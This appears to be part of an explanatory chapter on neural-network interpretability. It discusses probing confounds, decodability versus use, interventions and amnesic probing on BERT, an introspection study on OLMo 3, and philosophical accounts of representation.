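1. Matched pairs differ in the variable and in as little else as possible. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have the same style and length, but "Paris" also occurs more often with "France". Adding "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" breaks that link, since the familiar pairing is now true once and false once. Truth then equals the XOR of familiarity and negation, and linear probes can sometimes read XORs of unrelated features from a language model. Even a perfect score on all four sentences would therefore leave a rival.

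2. Splits by source keep whole corpora, templates or authors out of the probe's training data. A random split puts the same sources on both sides and rewards the probe for recognising them. Splitting by source works only if the remaining sources contain every label. With one dataset for each type of reasoning, leaving out LogiQA would leave no deductive examples to learn from.

3. Transfer tests change the suspected confound, as the test between drawing styles did for DINOv3. Reversing its relation to the label is more revealing than removing the relation, since a probe that reads only the confound then falls well below chance. Success excludes only the confounds that the test changed. Failure shows that this probe learned something else, but another probe might still find the variable.

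4. Conditioning on the confound means measuring success among examples that share the same value of it. Of the 500 encyclopedic statements in the first example, 475 are true, so always answering "true" gives 95% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Conditional probing does something similar if the confound serves as the baseline. Both methods depend on the cases in which the confound and the label disagree, and these may be few. If a probe gets 20 of the 25 false encyclopedic statements right, its true accuracy on such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. If the confound and the label never disagree, no statistical adjustment can separate them, and the researcher has to collect new examples.

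## Decodable variables and variables the network uses

Even when a probe finds exactly the intended variable, it shows only that the network carries that variable, not that the output depends on it. A network small enough to build by hand illustrates the difference.

### A direction that nothing reads

Suppose a network receives two signals, a and x. Each is 1 or −1, equally often and independently of the other, and the network's task is to output a. Its hidden layer copies both signals, and its output layer gives the second entry a weight of zero:

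h = (a, x)

output = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

The output never depends on x, but a linear probe with the weights (0, 1) reads x from the layer without error, on new examples as well as old ones. The variable accounts for half of the layer's variance, so it also has a high reverse predictivity. There is no confound, because the layer's second entry is x itself.

Training does not have to remove such a direction. Let u be the weight that copies x into the hidden layer, and v the weight from there to the output. If the loss is half the squared error, then

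gradient for u = −(a − output) × v × x

gradient for v = −(a − output) × u × x

The gradient for u is zero as long as v is zero, and the gradient for v averages to zero because x is unrelated to the error. Gradient descent on the full data therefore changes neither weight. A penalty on large weights would shrink u, but a probe can compensate with a larger weight of its own until rounding errors obscure the signal. In a transformer, anything an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

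A network can also use a variable without using the direction that the probe reads. Suppose the hidden layer is (x, 3x) and only the first entry affects the output. The smallest weights with which a probe can recover x are (0.1, 0.3), so nine-tenths of the probe's estimate of x comes from the second entry, which does not affect the output.

### What an intervention adds to a probe

A probe finds a statistical relation between the representation and the variable. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) points out that the classifiers used in brain imaging have no causal direction built in and work just as well when they predict a cause from its effect.

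In an intervention, researchers change the representation while keeping the input fixed, then run the rest of the network. In the first example, changing h from (1, 1) to (1, −1) reverses the probe's prediction of x but leaves the output at 1. Changing h to (−1, 1) reverses the output. In the Othello experiments, researchers also had to edit the activations to show that the network relied on the board. Interventions can mislead too, for instance by altering more of the representation than the researcher intended.

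### Training on tasks that do not need the variable

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a variable was useless. The networks had to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A property that never varies can't help a network tell one answer from another. To make tense useless, the researchers therefore kept only the 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

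For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large random samples of MultiNLI. They then probed all the networks for the property, using separate sentences in which it did vary. The probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 200 units. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage, with 50 being what guessing would score.

| How the network forms a sentence vector | Tense: random sample | Tense: constant | Subject number: random sample | Subject number: constant | Object number: random sample | Object number: constant |
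|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum state | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information the probes decoded came from the word vectors that every network started with, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the LSTM that averages its states. With random word vectors, too, accuracy was similar whether or not tense had varied in training.

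These results show that a probe's score is weak evidence of whether distinguishing tenses helped the network with its training task. Whether the networks used tense remains untested, since nobody changed the tense in the representation and checked the output. The random-sample networks may not have needed tense either, in which case we would expect similar scores. The constant datasets also probably contained some present-tense sentences, because the parser-based rules for labelling tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

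An artificial task in the same paper avoids most of these problems. The network received two strings of letters and had to classify whether they began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, at a random position after the first letter. The letter c is irrelevant to the right answer, so it cannot much affect the answers of a network that solves the task. Probes still detected c well above chance. It was harder to detect in smaller networks that solved the task equally well, which suggests that large networks carry irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

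### Removing a variable from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did change the representation. They removed linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and then deleted the direction that the classifier used. For a single direction w, this replaces each vector h with

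h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), removing the component of h along w leaves (−0.5, 0.5), whose dot product with w is zero. A second classifier may find the same property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the process until a new classifier was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

They also deleted equal numbers of random directions, because deleting directions can lower accuracy regardless of the information in them. The table shows the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

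| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy, random deletion (%) | Word accuracy, property deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
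| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a variable that can be decoded but that the network does not use. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information very slightly improves word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information (12 tags) lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowers it by about 4.

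The errors after that deletion are also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, it predicted "rotate" in place of "and" in one sentence and "say" in place of "of" in another. BERT replaced 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nouns or verbs before the deletion, and 3,982 afterwards. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence of use, because the procedure deleted nearly the whole vector and random deletion was almost as harmful.

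Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from deletion. This finding deserves less weight than the result for phrase boundaries because it covers only six properties, too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation. It also depends on measuring decodability by raw accuracy. Named entities have the highest raw accuracy, but the probe does only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. Subtracting that baseline from each property's accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.77. The phrase boundaries still refute the inference from decodability to use, since one clear exception is enough.

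The exception applies to BERT's last layer. When the word was hidden, deleting phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers reduced accuracy, so BERT may use them earlier and leave them in the vector afterwards. Similarly, deleting parts of speech with the word hidden reduced accuracy most around the third layer and at the twelfth, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a variable is easiest to decode may therefore not be the one where the network depends on it most.

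### Ablating selective units in image networks

The same mismatch appears among individual units of image classifiers. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared what probes can read from groups of units with what happens when those units are ablated (set to zero). They tested AlexNet on 50 image classes and three other networks on eight.

In one experiment, researchers sorted the units for each class and layer by selectivity (how much more active a unit is for that class than for others) and by average activity, which gave 16 equal-sized groups. They trained a linear probe to detect the class from each group's activity. They then ablated each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

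Probes were most accurate on the groups with the strongest preferences, whether for the class or against it. Most of the damage came from ablating the group that was both the most selective and the most active. In one layer of AlexNet, ablating that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while ablating many other groups that supported accurate probes had little effect. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where ablating several other groups also did damage.

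Part of this result follows from how Hayne and colleagues measured damage. They measured it only on images of the class in question, and a unit that prefers other images is already fairly inactive for these, so silencing it changes little. A probe can still use the unit's low activity as a sign that the class is present. This doesn't explain why silencing units that prefer the class but have low average activity does so little damage. These units probably add little to the sums in the next layer, whereas a probe can give them as much weight as it needs.

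### What a language model can report

Researchers can ask current language models about a variable and check the answer against a probe, which they could not do with BERT. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues did this in November 2026 with OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers also published copies from earlier stages of its training.

The researchers gave the model nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." They added a fixed vector to the activations for each word of one sentence, without changing the text. The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered, and the researchers took the digit from 1 to 9 that the model ranked highest as its answer. They also used a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the layer-24 activations at the position where the model was about to answer.

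When a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector was added at the first layer, the probe was 98.3% accurate after the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. The model's own accuracy at that point was 11.1%, the same as guessing. In the released base model, trained on trillions of tokens, the probe was 99.1% accurate and the model 89.6%. The information was therefore almost perfectly decodable early in training, when the model could not yet report it.

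The early failure does not prove that the model made no use of the information. A model at that stage may be unable to process the question, and the altered activations could still have affected other outputs. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model was given no examples. The later success does not show that the model uses the same features as the probe. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention on those features could test this.

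The size of the gap also depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 of the released model instead, the probe was 83.1% accurate and the model was 37.7% accurate. Someone who tested only that layer would conclude that the model has poor access to the information, although it does far better when the vector is added at an earlier layer.

Before any training, the probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In separate networks with random weights, when the prompt contained no question and the added vector was twice as long, a probe still identified the sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens of text. Attention carries traces of a large disturbance to later positions even when the network has not been trained to use them.

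### Accounts of representation that require use

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require a representation to help explain what a system does, and a direction in a network's activations cannot do that if the network doesn't use it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns this requirement into three criteria that researchers can test with probes and interventions.

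**Information.** The activations carry information about the variable. A probe with a low enough loss on new examples establishes this.

A network uses a variable if it relies on information about that variable to perform its task. To test this, researchers make the activations less informative about the variable, leave other variables alone, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it uses the number of the subject, erasing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch to "was" would show that the erasure damaged the model, but not that the model used number.

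Activations represent a variable only if they can also misrepresent it. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the activations to mark the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The hand-built network meets the first criterion for x but not the second. BERT's 12-tag parts of speech do well on both, since deleting the part-of-speech information made BERT confuse "and" with "rotate", the kind of error one would expect. Harding describes the criteria as an ideal that experiments approximate to varying degrees, because no one can check that an edit leaves every other variable unchanged. *Representation in large language models* keeps conditions much like the first two but drops the misrepresentation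 criterion, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than decodability for saying that a model believes something. An internal marker of truth should be accurate about settled facts, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences, and uniform, meaning that the same way of reading it works for different subjects. The model should also use the marker in producing its output. All four standards are matters of degree. Truth probes that fail on negated sentences fall short on coherence, even if they are accurate on simple ones.

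It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of belief than one of grammar. If a researcher edits the model's representation of a plural subject to make it singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". With belief, the expected change depends on what the model is trying to do, since accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tasks where the goal is obvious. For example, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, that is some evidence that the representation guides its advice.

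### The case for a weaker notion of encoding

Many researchers use "encodes" without implying that the network uses the variable, and they have good reasons. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information that the system actually uses. They argue that these notions suit different projects and that the stricter ones are not more correct. Linear decoding concerns the second notion, because it tests whether information is available in a convenient form.

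For some purposes, it is enough to know that a variable is decodable. An engineer adapting a model to a new task cares whether its activations contain the right information in an accessible form, even if the original model did not use it. Changing a single outgoing weight in the hand-built network would make it use x, and models tend to adopt easily extracted features in further training. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where brain activity that tracks an intended movement without driving any muscle could be ideal for controlling a robotic arm.

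A strict requirement of use must also specify when the use has to occur. A brain may hold something in working memory and never need to act on it, and most people would still say that the brain represented it. Similarly, a language model might carry the tense of a sentence through a passage where nothing depends on tense, then rely on it in the next paragraph. An experiment limited to the first passage would find no effect. So an intervention that has no effect shows only that the variable did not matter to the measured outputs, not that the network never uses it.

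The weaker notion can't support explanations of behaviour, though. If "encodes tense" means only that a probe can read tense, then finding that a model encodes tense gives no reason to think that tense affected the verb the model produced. The weaker notion is also very permissive. Baker and colleagues note that if carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement.

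Evidence that a system uses some pattern of activity can still leave open what that activity represents. Neuroscientists have identified activity in the frog's brain that helps it catch prey, but they still disagree about exactly what the activity represents and in what format.
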